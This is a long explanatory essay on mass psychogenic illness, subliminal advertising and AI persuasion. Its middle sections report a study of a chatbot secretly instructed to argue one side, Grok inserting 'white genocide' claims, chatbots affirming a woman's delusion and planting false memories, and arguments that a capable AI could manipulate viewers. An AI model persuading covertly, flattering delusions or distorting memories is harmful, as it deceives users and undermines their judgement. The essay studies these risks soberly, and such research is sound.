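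The study's design produced some of this agreement. All the patients had seen this kind of content because the team included only people who had. Many young Germans had watched the channel anyway, and the researchers who compared the symptoms already believed that the patients were copying Zimmermann. But coincidence is unlikely to explain why half of a group of strangers gave their illness an old person's first name.

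### How the symptoms differ from Tourette syndrome

In Tourette syndrome, simple tics such as blinking are common, and tics typically start in the face and move down the body over time. The Hannover patients instead averaged 12 complex movements, such as throwing food or hitting someone, and 19 complex utterances, but only one or two simple movements and about two simple sounds. The team counted 471 different utterances, some of them ten words long. Only a small share of people with Tourette syndrome have swearing tics, and those who do usually repeat a few single words.

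The timing was also different. Twenty-seven patients said the symptoms had started abruptly, and their average age was 19. Fifteen of the 32 also had Tourette syndrome, and their ordinary tics had begun at an average age of seven. People with Tourette syndrome can usually hold back their tics for a few minutes, and tend to have fewer around other people. Half of the Hannover patients could hold back their symptoms for 15 minutes or more, 25 were sometimes free of them for hours, and many had worse symptoms around other people.

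Other doctors had mistaken the condition for tics or Tourette syndrome in 30 of the 32 cases. Twenty patients had taken medicine for tics, trying 2.4 different drugs on average.

*Tourette syndrome research highlights from 2021* describes a separate analysis of popular "Tourette" videos on TikTok, which found many of the same unusual features. People threw objects in 22% of the videos, hurt themselves in 28% and used phrases of more than three words in 46%. Over half the videos showed obscene words or gestures. The patients therefore resemble the people in popular videos more than they resemble typical people with Tourette syndrome, as expected if they had copied the videos. But the people in the videos might already have had the functional condition, so the resemblance does not show who copied whom.

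### Pandemic, vulnerability or recommendation

Müller-Vahl and Edwards (2021), in *Mind the Difference Between Primary Tics and Functional Tic-like Behaviors*, write that specialists around the world had seen such cases since spring 2019, and that doctors linked them to influencers and to the Covid-19 pandemic. The pandemic cannot have started the German outbreak, because at least 19 of the 32 patients fell ill before Germany's first Covid case in January 2020, the first of them in February 2019. Lockdowns may still have contributed by increasing anxiety and time online, and doctors saw more functional disorders in general during the pandemic.

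Many of the patients were struggling before they fell ill. Thirty had other psychiatric symptoms, most often difficulty in making friends or fitting into groups, and 15 had been bullied. Twenty-two had recently faced a specific stress, such as a parents' separation or a conflict at school. Fremer and colleagues also report that every patient had an unconscious inner conflict or a weakness in personality structure. That finding is hard to interpret, because the study had no healthy comparison group and the interviewers knew the diagnosis. Interviewers who look for unconscious conflicts may find them in most teenagers. The clinic also probably saw the more severe cases.

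Recommendation software may have contributed, since a platform that shows people more of what they watch will show more tics to a teenager who lingers on them. The Hannover study can't test this because it recorded whether patients had watched the channel, but not how much or how they found it. The existence of such videos doesn't fully explain the outbreak. *The Rise of Functional Tic-Like Behaviors* cites a 2011 review in which specialists classed 66% of the YouTube videos of movement disorders as functional, but no comparable wave followed for years. The new factor in 2019 was a single very popular performer whom patients liked, at least at first.

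In Britain, Canada and the United States, where the best-known performer was a young woman, about nine in ten patients were female. In Hannover half were male, and in another German group of 13, males outnumbered females. The difference suggests that people are more likely to develop the symptoms of someone they identify with, but this is a comparison between a few clinics, which may also differ in whom they treat.

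### Le Roy, New York

An outbreak in the small town of Le Roy falls between the older pattern and the German one. Between October 2011 and June 2012, twenty people there developed tics, verbal outbursts and other symptoms. Nineteen were pupils at the same school, eighteen girls and one boy, and the twentieth was a 37-year-old woman. Doctors diagnosed most of them with conversion disorder, an older name for functional neurological disorder.

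Most of these patients could have seen one another's symptoms in the corridor, as in a traditional outbreak. But some also uploaded videos of their symptoms to YouTube and Facebook, and *The Rise of Functional Tic-Like Behaviors* reports that researchers have implicated both sites in the spread. In Germany, patients who had never met had the same symptoms. Eleven of the 32 had presented their symptoms on social media as tics or Tourette syndrome, so other people could have copied them.

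### How expecting an illness can produce it

The usual explanation combines expectation with attention. People constantly have faint bodily sensations, such as a tight stomach or slight dizziness, and ignore most of them. Someone who expects to feel sick checks for these sensations, notices them and takes them as confirmation. Anxious people also breathe faster, which can cause dizziness and tingling. Because these symptoms are real, they seem to confirm the danger.

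Psychologists call a harmful effect of expectation a nocebo effect, the reverse of a placebo effect. In 2007 Lorber, Mazzoni and Kirsch asked students to inhale a harmless substance, telling them it was a suspected environmental toxin that caused headache, nausea, itchy skin and drowsiness. The students who inhaled it reported more symptoms than those who did not, especially the four they had been warned about. Some also watched a woman, secretly working for the researchers, inhale it and appear to fall ill. Women who saw this reported still more of the four symptoms, but men did not.

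News coverage can lead people to expect symptoms. In 2013 Witthöft and Rubin showed people either a television report about the supposed health risks of wifi or an unrelated film, then exposed everyone to a fake wifi signal for 15 minutes. About half of the 147 participants reported symptoms that they blamed on the signal. The report's warning increased symptoms in people who were already anxious.

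These experiments produced mild symptoms that lasted minutes, in people filling in questionnaires. No experiment has made volunteers shout and throw things for weeks by showing them a video, so the explanation of the tic outbreaks rests on indirect evidence. The role of attention is the best supported part of that explanation. Distraction lessened the symptoms in 31 of the 32 Hannover patients, and many had none while concentrating, exercising or playing a game. Patients also feel that the movements happen by themselves, although many can hold them back for a while. This resembles the "cold control" account of hypnosis, in which people produce an action without being aware that they intend it.

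### Who falls ill, and what ends an outbreak

Bartholomew and the psychiatrist Simon Wessely concluded from earlier outbreaks that anyone can react this way in the right circumstances. The Hannover results suggest that vulnerability matters. Both may be true, because a frightening event, such as a strange smell, can affect a whole school class, whereas a video reaches millions of people who are not frightened, and perhaps only the most vulnerable respond.

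Most patients in the tic outbreaks were teenagers or young adults. The median age in Hannover was 18, though four patients were between 30 and 53. Fremer and colleagues suggest that adolescents are trying out identities, and that an influencer offers a role in which they can break rules without blame. Fourteen of the 32 patients had marked conflicts about independence, and the most common symptoms were insults and forbidden gestures. The explanation is speculative, but it fits the content of the symptoms better than pandemic stress does. Adolescents also spend their days in large groups of peers and watch a lot of online video.

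Once the symptoms begin, other people's reactions can keep them going. Nineteen patients had received privileges, such as permission to leave the classroom or do fewer chores, and 18 had received more affection or attention. Patients can receive these benefits without having planned to.

Outbreaks tend to fade when the people around the patients stop treating the supposed cause as real. Intense media coverage seems to make outbreaks worse, and so can an official response. When managers at a factory in Singapore called in a medicine man, the ritual seemed to prolong the illness.

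An accurate diagnosis can help too. Four of the Hannover patients improved markedly as soon as they heard that they had a functional disorder. After an average of about five months, 17 of the 32 patients reported improvement, typically by about 80%, and four of those 17 had received no treatment. But others had not improved after months, and five still insisted that they had Tourette syndrome. The follow-up ranged from six days to 19 months, and the study had no comparison group. Other researchers have found that adults recover less well than adolescents.

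The right kind of knowledge therefore protects people from such illness, though not from the effects of flashing lights or illusions. But telling a worried person that a cartoon or video has made hundreds of people ill may create the expectation that produces the symptoms.

### Whether anyone could aim it

Mass psychogenic illness can spread through a video, a news report or a conversation, because it depends on what people think they are seeing and whether they identify with the person who is ill. Each new patient can then pass it on. It does not need a precise stimulus, unlike a flashing image, which must meet exact limits of speed and brightness, or an altered photograph, which must carry a calculated pattern.

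This also makes it hard to control. Nothing suggests that Zimmermann meant to make anyone ill. His videos had about 315 million views by the end of 2021, and the 44 patients in Hannover equal one per 50,000 of his 2.2 million subscribers. Other clinics saw patients too, so the true rate was higher, but almost everyone who watched stayed well. No researcher has shown that a sender can choose who will fall ill or with what symptoms, although the German patients suggest that a popular example can influence the form an illness takes.

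No published account appears to describe an outbreak that AI-generated content started or spread. Delusions linked to chatbots are a separate problem, since they develop in one person's own conversations. The Hannover patients knew Zimmermann only from a screen, so a generated performer might have the same effect as a real one, but nobody has tested this. The performer's creator would first need an audience that liked the character, and even then there is no known way to make more than a tiny fraction of that audience ill.

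## Steering choices, beliefs and memories

A performer whose videos spread an illness doesn't control who falls ill, but advertisers and political campaigners want a particular result, such as a sale or a vote. In 1957 James Vicary, an American market researcher, seemed to have found a way to get such results without anyone noticing.

### Hidden messages in the cinema

Vicary told a press conference that he had flashed the slogans "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" onto a cinema screen in New Jersey for three milliseconds every five seconds during the film *Picnic*. Over six weeks, he said, popcorn sales rose by 58% and soda sales by 18%. Psychologists call such messages subliminal, meaning too brief or faint to notice. Scientific American's *How Advertisements Manipulate Behavior* describes the public fury that followed. Britain, Australia and the American broadcasters' association banned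 subliminal advertising without waiting for more evidence. Other researchers could not reproduce the result, and after five years Vicary admitted his experiment had been "a gimmick".

Others tried hidden messages without success. In 1978 a television station in Kansas flashed "Now call the chief" during a report on a serial killer, who stayed free until 2005. In 1991 Anthony Greenwald and his colleagues gave 237 people music tapes with hidden messages that were supposed to improve either memory or self-confidence, and deliberately mislabeled half of the tapes. After five weeks of daily listening, neither memory nor self-confidence had improved, but people believed they had improved in whichever one was on the label.

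### Thirsty people and iced tea

The best-known evidence for a real effect comes from Karremans, Stroebe and Claus (2006), in *Beyond Vicary’s fantasies*. Their volunteers did an attention task while the words "Lipton Ice", a brand of iced tea, flashed up for 23 milliseconds at a time. A comparison group saw flashes of nonsense syllables. Everyone then chose between Lipton Ice and mineral water. In a second experiment, the researchers also gave half the volunteers salty drops to make them thirsty. Among thirsty people, more than 80% chose Lipton Ice after the hidden messages, compared with 30% of the comparison group. Among people who were not thirsty, the figures were about half and 20%.

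Stroebe proposes that thirsty people tend to choose whichever drink comes to mind first, and that a hidden message can briefly make a name easier to recall. This would explain why earlier experiments with Coca-Cola failed, since that name already came to mind easily. In a later experiment, the messages affected only thirsty people who liked Lipton Ice but did not drink it regularly. So even on this evidence, a hidden message cannot create a desire, though it may influence a choice between two things a person would happily take.

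The jump from 30% to 80% is probably too large to be real. Huestegge's *Effects of subliminal brand priming on subsequent consumer choice* describes two attempts to repeat the finding. The first, with 230 people, gave some hints of an effect. The second focused on the condition that should have worked best, by making all 146 participants as thirsty as possible, and found no effect.

Older experiments also point to a small effect at most. *A Meta-Analysis of Consumer Choice and Subliminal Advertising* (Trappey, 1996) combined 23 results from nine articles and found an average correlation of 0.0585 between seeing a hidden message and choosing the product. That is about what we would see if 53 in 100 people chose the product after a hidden message and 47 in 100 chose it without one. Trappey concluded that the technique was ineffective. A larger review, *From Primed Concepts to Action*, covered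 133 studies in which people came across words in passing and then did something related to them. The average effect was about a third of a standard deviation, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd. But many of those words were plainly visible, so this result is weak evidence about hidden ones.

The effects of hidden messages also fade quickly. Muscarella, Brintazzoli and colleagues write in *Short- and Long-Term Effects of Conscious, Minimally Conscious and Unconscious Brand Logos* (2013) that earlier experiments usually found the influence disappeared within a few hundred milliseconds. Their own experiments found an effect that lasted five seconds. People who had barely glimpsed a brand's logo recognised its name about 26 milliseconds faster than an unrelated brand's. The researchers also criticise how earlier advertising experiments checked that nobody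 had seen the messages, because those checks may have missed people who had.

In an experiment described in The Psychologist, the Lipton Ice researchers and others found that a warning seemed to protect people from subliminal advertising. The warning was obviously connected to the choice that followed, so a general notice that a cinema uses hidden messages might work less well.

### The EU's ban

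The European Union's AI Act nevertheless restricts subliminal techniques. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use techniques "beyond a person's consciousness", or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, if they meet certain conditions. The technique must distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The ban covers systems designed to have this effect and those that have it unintentionally.

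These conditions exclude almost everything that experimenters have achieved with hidden messages, such as getting people to choose iced tea over mineral water, which harms nobody. The EU's older law on audiovisual media is stricter and prohibits subliminal advertising outright, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* notes.

The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* call for a narrow reading of the bans because the penalties are so high. A company can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The guidelines also expect companies that offer general-purpose chatbots to build in safeguards against harmful manipulation before release. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* adds that the ban also covers techniques that people know are subliminal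 but cannot resist. The experiments with warnings suggest that people can resist hidden advertising, at least, when they know about it.

### An opponent trained to steer choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, ran the experiment closest to an adversarial attack on human decisions. They trained a program to steer people by controlling the outcomes of their choices, without hiding anything.

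The researchers began with records of people playing a simple game under normal conditions, and trained a neural network to predict each player's next move from the moves and rewards so far. They then trained a second network, the adversary, against this imitation player, rewarding it whenever the player did what the researchers wanted. Finally, the trained adversary played against new people. Like the makers of adversarial images, the researchers were relying on an attack developed against a stand-in to work on the real target.

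In one game, players repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiley face, worth one cent, if their choice had earned a reward. The game and the training records from 484 people came from a competition that Dan and Loewenstein (2019) launched in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* to test whether mathematical models of choice can influence people better than general psychological principles can. The adversary had to make people prefer one particular square. It decided before each choice which squares would pay, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game, so it could not make one square pay more often.

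The 157 people who played against the adversary chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In simulations, the adversary began by rewarding the target square until the player settled on it. It then assigned rewards to the other square when the player was unlikely to choose it, so most of those rewards went unclaimed. Some players would try the other square once, get nothing and go back to the target. For these players, the adversary put the reward on the other square on the turn right after they tried it.

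The second game tested self-control. Players had to press a key whenever they saw one shape, which appeared in 90% of the 350 rounds, and hold back when they saw another. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes. Players made 11.7 mistakes on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary put more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people were more likely to make mistakes, but spread them out enough that players did not become alert.

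In the third game, the adversary played the partner. Players received 20 units in each of ten rounds and could invest any part of them with the partner. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the partner decided how much to pay back. One version of the adversary aimed to earn as much as possible. It paid back generously at first to gain the player's trust, then paid less, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner who paid back at random. Another version aimed for equal earnings and narrowed the gap, so the same method can also serve the player's interests.

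The adversary had several advantages in all three games. It controlled the rewards, shapes or repayments that players saw, and in the first and third games it also adjusted to each player's moves. Players had only a few possible moves and couldn't look for information elsewhere. They were playing for cents and had little reason to be suspicious. The adversary was trained on records of hundreds of people playing the same game, and nobody has such records for a decision like buying a house.

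The attack's success also depended on which model the adversary was trained on. An adversary trained on a standard learning algorithm produced the target choice only 58.1% of the time when tested on the researchers' model of human players, compared with 76.4% for an adversary trained on that model. Real people were harder to steer than the model, making the target choice 70% of the time.

Outside the laboratory, the nearest equivalent is probably an app or a gambling site that controls when its users win, records every action and has millions of past sessions to learn from. Dezfouli and colleagues did not test one, and a 20-point shift in a game with trivial stakes does not show how much money a person would lose. But their method needed no theory of human weakness, because it learned its tactics from records of ordinary play.

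### A chatbot that argues in secret

A chatbot is less predictable, and its users can talk about anything. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began bringing up claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. This was so clumsy that people noticed, but it raised the fear that a company could do the same thing subtly.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this on 3,160 registered voters in three American states. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and other features of commercial chatbots, and participants used it for four weeks to get comfortable with it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody, whenever the subject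 could come up naturally. The other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

The covert arguments shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation by 0.36. To illustrate these effects, the researchers treated one question as a vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month. The covert chatbot would have changed the result by 1 percentage point, though the true figure could be zero or nearly 4. The open conversation would have changed it by 21.

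This is partly because basic income came up in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the group had come across it, so the researchers added a daily economics story and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even then, 40% never encountered it. But people who did hear the arguments shifted their views by only about 0.068 standard deviations, a fifth as much as after an open conversation. Those who had more such conversations did not change their minds more. The covert arguments were also shorter, with about 54 words on basic income in a typical conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

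The comparison somewhat favors the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, while people might have read the covert arguments weeks before the final survey. Among people who had an opening for the subject within a day of that survey, the covert effect was larger, about 0.1 standard deviations.

A company that made its chatbot argue harder would risk discovery. Even the restrained version made people slightly more likely to say the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. But the researchers changed only the chatbot's written instructions, whereas a company could train a model to be more persuasive. The participants also knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material, which could have made them more guarded than ordinary users.

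### AI against debating champions

AI can persuade people through open argument. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader. People in Britain rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The table shows how far each persuader moved their ratings, compared with a chat about a non-political topic.

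| Persuader | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | 13 to 14 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. During the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their past conversations.

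The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived at once, while the debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups, this number closely tracked the size of the effect. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people were almost completely unable to tell when their partner had made things up.

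The AI also beat professional fundraisers at raising real money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

When the researchers contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had nearly disappeared. If the effect of the open conversation about basic income faded at the same rate, it would fall from 21 points to about 3. A campaign would have to repeat the conversation or hold it just before the vote, and would need voters willing to spend 15 minutes on it without being paid.

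Tailoring an argument to the individual might make it more persuasive, but the evidence is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts a 2024 study, in which messages fitted to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, with a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues that found only small gains. Labelling a message as AI-written has not been found to make it less persuasive.

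### False memories

Memories can be easier to change than opinions, because people often have little reason to defend them. The psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people a film of a car accident. They asked some viewers how fast the cars were going when they "smashed" into each other, and asked others the same question with the word "contacted." The first group guessed about 41 miles per hour, and the second guessed about 32.

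*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) applied the same idea to witness interviews. Two hundred people watched a video of a crime, and some of them then answered questions that included five misleading ones. For example, a question might mention a gun when the robber had a knife. People interviewed by a language-model chatbot formed over three times as many false memories as people who had no misleading questions, and 1.7 times as many as people who read the misleading questions in a written survey. The chatbot probably produced more false memories than the survey because it confirmed people's wrong answers and elaborated on them. A week later, the false memories were as common as before.

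Pictures can also create false memories. In *Synthetic Human Memories* (2024), 200 people looked at photographs and later saw either the same ones or versions altered by AI. Short AI-generated videos made from the altered photographs had the strongest effect, roughly doubling the number of false recollections. People were also somewhat more confident in those recollections.

Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) describes a 2026 study by Mattea Sim and colleagues at Georgetown University and the University of Washington. The 331 participants watched an animation in which a red car came to a junction with either a stop sign or a yield sign, then turned and hit a pedestrian. One or two days later they read a summary of the incident. People who read an accurate summary remembered the key details correctly 83.6% of the time, compared with 44.8% for those who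 read an inaccurate one. Telling people that an AI had written the summary made no difference, nor did their trust in AI or their familiarity with it.

The gap of 39 points probably overstates the false summary's effect. An accurate summary reminds people of the right answer, so 83.6% may be higher than they would have scored unaided. Someone who never noticed the road sign also has no memory to distort, and reasonably accepts the summary. Participants given the false summary certainly answered wrongly more often, but it is harder to say how many had lost a memory they once had. The distinction hardly matters to a court, because the witness gives the wrong answer either way.

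In a separate test, the researchers asked ChatGPT and Gemini to summarise videos of this kind. On average the summaries left out about half of the central events, and 95% did not mention that the car had hit somebody. These errors were mostly omissions, whereas the memory experiment planted a false detail. A police officer might be puzzled by a summary with no collision and go back to the footage, but would have no reason to question the wrong sign.

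### Delusions after long conversations

More seriously, doctors have reported that a small number of people developed delusions (false beliefs held despite clear evidence against them) during weeks of intensive chatbot use. The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in 2023 that chatbots might cause delusions in people prone to psychosis, and case reports began to appear in 2025.

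Joseph Pierre and other psychiatrists in San Francisco described a 26-year-old woman who came to believe she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. She had no history of psychosis. In her chat records, the chatbot encouraged the belief and reassured her that she was not crazy. She recovered in hospital with antipsychotic medicine, then relapsed three months later.

Such records are good evidence that a chatbot can agree with a delusion and elaborate on it. Developers know that chatbots tend to agree with their users, partly because people rate agreeable answers more highly. It is much harder to show that the chatbot caused the illness. The woman had also been sleeping badly and taking prescription stimulants, and both can bring on psychosis. Before her relapse she had stopped taking the antipsychotic and resumed using both the stimulants and the chatbot. People who are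 becoming manic often sleep little and talk a great deal, so heavy chatbot use can be an early symptom. Patients have also long built their delusions around the technology of the day, including radio and television.

Many cases will also occur by coincidence. Roughly 25 in 100,000 people first develop a psychotic illness each year, so about 25,000 of every 100 million chatbot users would do so even if chatbots had no effect. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. That is many people, but schizophrenia and bipolar disorder together affect around 1% of adults, so the estimate alone does not show that chatbots make people ill.

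A study could settle whether chatbots cause delusions by following heavy users and similar light users over time and recording who was already unwell at the start. Case reports cannot settle it because doctors only see the people who fell ill. The cases also do not suggest that anyone could use a chatbot to steer a person to a chosen belief, since the beliefs developed over long conversations in which the patients contributed at least half of the ideas. For now, the most plausible view is that chatbots can deepen or prolong delusions in vulnerable people, and it is unclear whether they can start them in anyone else.

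### Why the content has to make sense

Influences on choices, beliefs and memories seem to work only if the person understands something about the content, whereas flashing lights can trigger a seizure in someone who has no idea what is on the screen. In the Lipton Ice experiments, flashing nonsense syllables did not have the effect that flashing the brand name did. Rock bands were sued in the 1980s over supposed backward messages in their songs, but researchers repeatedly found that speech played backwards left no measurable trace in memory. In the experiment by Dezfouli and colleagues, a smiley face steered players only because they knew it meant a cent.

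People can be influenced by what something means to them without being aware that they understood it. Scientific American describes a British supermarket that played French accordion music on some days and German brass bands on others. Shoppers bought more French wine on the French days and more German wine on the German days, although very few could say afterwards whether they had heard any music. The music could influence them only because they associated it with a country. Similarly, the barely visible image changes that bias people's choices may carry traces of a category that viewers have learned to recognise.

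Meaning lets a sender choose the outcome. An argument for basic income moves people towards supporting it, and a summary that mentions a yield sign produces memories of a yield sign. But people can also disagree with content, check it or not care about it, which may be why the covert chatbot achieved so little even when its arguments reached people. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so auditors who regularly ask it the same questions could notice when its answers start to favour one side.

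## The argument over images that could disable or control a viewer

Fiction writers have imagined a picture that stops the brain of anyone who sees it, far more powerful than any that researchers have made. The best-known version is in "BLIT", a short story by the British writer David Langford that the magazine *Interzone* published in 1988. A terrorist sprays a stencilled pattern called the Parrot on walls at night, wearing distorting goggles to protect himself. Four police officers look at the stencil and die. The terrorist later dies in his cell, when his memory assembles the pattern from his blurred glimpses of it.

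SF Encyclopedia's entry *Basilisks*, which Langford wrote, lists earlier examples of the idea. In A. E. van Vogt's stories from the 1940s, aliens draw simple patterns that implant hypnotic commands in anyone who sees them. In Piers Anthony's *Macroscope* (1969), a broadcast from space destroys every mind intelligent enough to follow it.

Langford added an explanation borrowed from mathematics, which he told Liptak in *Author Spotlight* came from Douglas Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. The logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Hofstadter compares such a statement to a record whose vibrations destroy the machine that plays it. Langford wondered whether some image could do the same to human vision. In Ansible's *What if ... the human brain could be hacked into?*, an essay on his website,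 he says he hopes such images are impossible.

Gödel's theorem gives little reason to think that such images are possible. A formal system doesn't break down when it meets a statement it cannot prove. People who think about a paradox or look at an impossible figure are puzzled for a while and then move on. The record is a better comparison because it physically destroys the player. Flickering light can similarly trigger seizures in photosensitive people, but it doesn't do so through an unthinkable thought.

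Langford returned to the idea several times. His *comp.basilisk FAQ*, first published in *Nature* in 1999, is an imaginary help page from a world that has banned nearly all pictures from the internet. In "Different Kinds of Darkness" (2000), schoolchildren dare each other to look at a milder pattern for longer and longer, and one of them later survives the Parrot. Other novelists, including Greg Egan and Ken MacLeod, borrowed the idea. One of MacLeod's characters calls it an old joke that wastes resources whenever somebody acts on the slight chance that it is real.

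In Richard Ngo's story "Trojan Sky" (2025), hostile machines create such images. Villagers teach their children never to look at the night sky or at certain animals, because the patterns turn people into "glitchers", who shamble about and can infect others with their gestures. The narrator, who seems to be immune, helps a shaman study captured glitchers. He then discovers that he and the shaman are also victims, affected more subtly, and that their research will create more victims. Ngo, an AI researcher, told readers that the stars in the story are satellites that together form a screen, which plays a video to anyone who looks up.

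Langford's picture is a mathematical accident, whereas Ngo's comes from a deliberate search by something more capable than its victims. In "BLIT", readers of a popular magazine stumble on similar patterns by zooming into a fractal. Between the two stories, researchers discovered adversarial examples, which showed that a search like the one in Ngo's story works on machines.

### What the strong claim says

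The strong claim is that a capable AI could compute a picture, video or sound that disables most of the people who perceive it, or controls what they do. Control would be much harder, because it requires one particular pattern of brain activity out of an enormous number, while any severe enough disturbance would disable someone. Targeted and untargeted attacks on a classifier differ in the same way. The difficulty also depends on whether one stimulus has to work on a whole crowd or the attacker can design a separate one for each person.

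The argument that such images could exist is that human brains, like image classifiers, may have weaknesses that only a deliberate search would find. Classifiers seemed reliable until researchers used gradients to search for their mistakes. Evolution and experience prepared people for camouflage, mimicry and liars, but no opponent has ever computed the most damaging input for a human brain. Seizures triggered by images show that a picture can disable some people even if they don't understand it. An attacker has no direct access to the brain's workings, but encoding models, which predict how neurons respond to images, now offer a rough substitute. Researchers have already used them to design images that drive neurons in monkeys well beyond their usual range.

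One reader of "Trojan Sky" argued that the eyes can probably take in enough information for a powerful system to install a new pattern of behaviour in a viewer. He estimated that they send the brain about 8 million bits a second, or about 60 megabytes for each minute of video. Those signals change the chemistry of brain cells, and advertisers can already influence those changes a little.

That figure is only an upper limit on control and doesn't show how close an attacker could get to it. Another reader answered that sight influences behaviour mostly through a judgement of what something looks like, which contains far less information than the original signal. On this view, an advertisement affects people much as seeing its content in person would.

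Others draw a parallel with software. Quillette's *Move 37 and the Coming Mindhack* (2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude Mythos found a sixteen-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Automated tests had run the faulty code five million times without detecting the flaw. In a controlled benchmark, the model turned about 72% of the flaws it had identified into working attacks. The article's title extends the concern to minds. An opinion piece co-written by Vincent Ginis of the Brussels university VUB also moves from Mythos to the human brain, which it calls "another complex system full of vulnerabilities".

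But FFmpeg is an easier target than a brain because anyone can read its code and run it as often as they like. The flaws may also differ in kind. One critic of the comparison points out that a software flaw can give an attacker total control of a computer, whereas a human weakness such as a taste for junk food might make someone eat 5% more.

### Feeds and values

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who worked on both Google studies of altered photographs, describes a more modest form of control. In *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, he writes of noticing that he has scrolled through Twitter for two hours, although its software only rearranges existing posts. If a system could generate video, sound and text live, and use his online history to tailor them to his brain, he thinks he "wouldn't stand a chance". He expects he would become as addicted or outraged as its owner wanted, or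 buy whatever soda it recommended.

His laboratory evidence shows a slight bias in which picture people call more cat-like, which is a much weaker effect than addiction. The time he loses on Twitter is more relevant, although it shows only that a feed can hold a willing person's attention. The generated feed he fears would also be full of things he understands and enjoys, which makes it a very different threat from the Parrot.

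The computer engineer Wei Dai applies the comparison with machine learning to human values. Machine-learning systems tend to fail on inputs unlike their training data, and he sees no reason why human judgements of good and bad should be an exception. He came to suspect that people behave sensibly only in a small range of possible situations, and badly in many of those around it. If so, an AI that does what its users want could still do great harm, by putting them in situations where their judgement of good and bad fails or by finding arguments that are extremely persuasive but false.

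Another researcher objected that people can reason explicitly and notice when they are out of their depth. Explicit reasoning has also worked well in environments very unlike the ones in which humans evolved, whereas adversarial examples fool image classifiers with pictures almost identical to their training images. Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning can check each other, but replied that both can be wrong in the same direction. He expects this check to fail against an opponent much stronger than other humans, and suggests that Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults are cases where it has already failed.

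These examples support Dai's general point, because people can come to endorse terrible things. But this took years of speeches, social pressure and threats, so the examples are weak evidence of what a picture could do in a minute. A third participant agreed that some inputs make people behave badly, and disputed only how urgent the problem is compared with getting an AI to do what its users intend.

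### Objections from readers of "Trojan Sky"

The discussion under Ngo's story contains a fuller case against the strong claim. One objection concerns transfer, where an attack built against one system also works on another. Any attacker without access to the victim's brain must rely on it. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on adversarial examples, discusses why attacks transfer between networks at all. If each network had its own accidental faults, transfer would be as strange as several hastily written programs sharing the same bug.

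The likely explanation is that the networks have learned the same real regularities. The essay describes an experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who trained a network only on altered pictures. They altered pictures of birds, for example, so that a classifier took them for bicycles, and labelled them "bicycle". The network then did well on ordinary photographs, so the alterations must have contained information that helps to identify bicycles, although people do not notice it. When the target is an adversarially trained network, people can see the information too. For example, an attack on one that reads handwritten digits turns a 9 into a 7 or a 4 by deleting part of its loop.

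The sceptic in the discussion concluded that image changes that work on very different systems do so because they mean something to anyone who has learned to see. An attacker using such changes can make a dog look like a frog, but cannot take over the viewer with a meaningless pattern. This fits the experiments on people, where the large effects came from changes viewers could recognise.

The argument covers only weaknesses that people share with image networks. Flicker causes seizures through the wiring of the human visual cortex, and no attack on a photograph classifier would have revealed this. A model fitted to brain recordings might find other weaknesses that are common among people but absent from classifiers. However, those weaknesses would have to lie within the ordinary range of its recordings, or the model would have to predict correctly far outside that range. The MIT model overestimated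 the effects on monkeys even when the changes to photographs were small.

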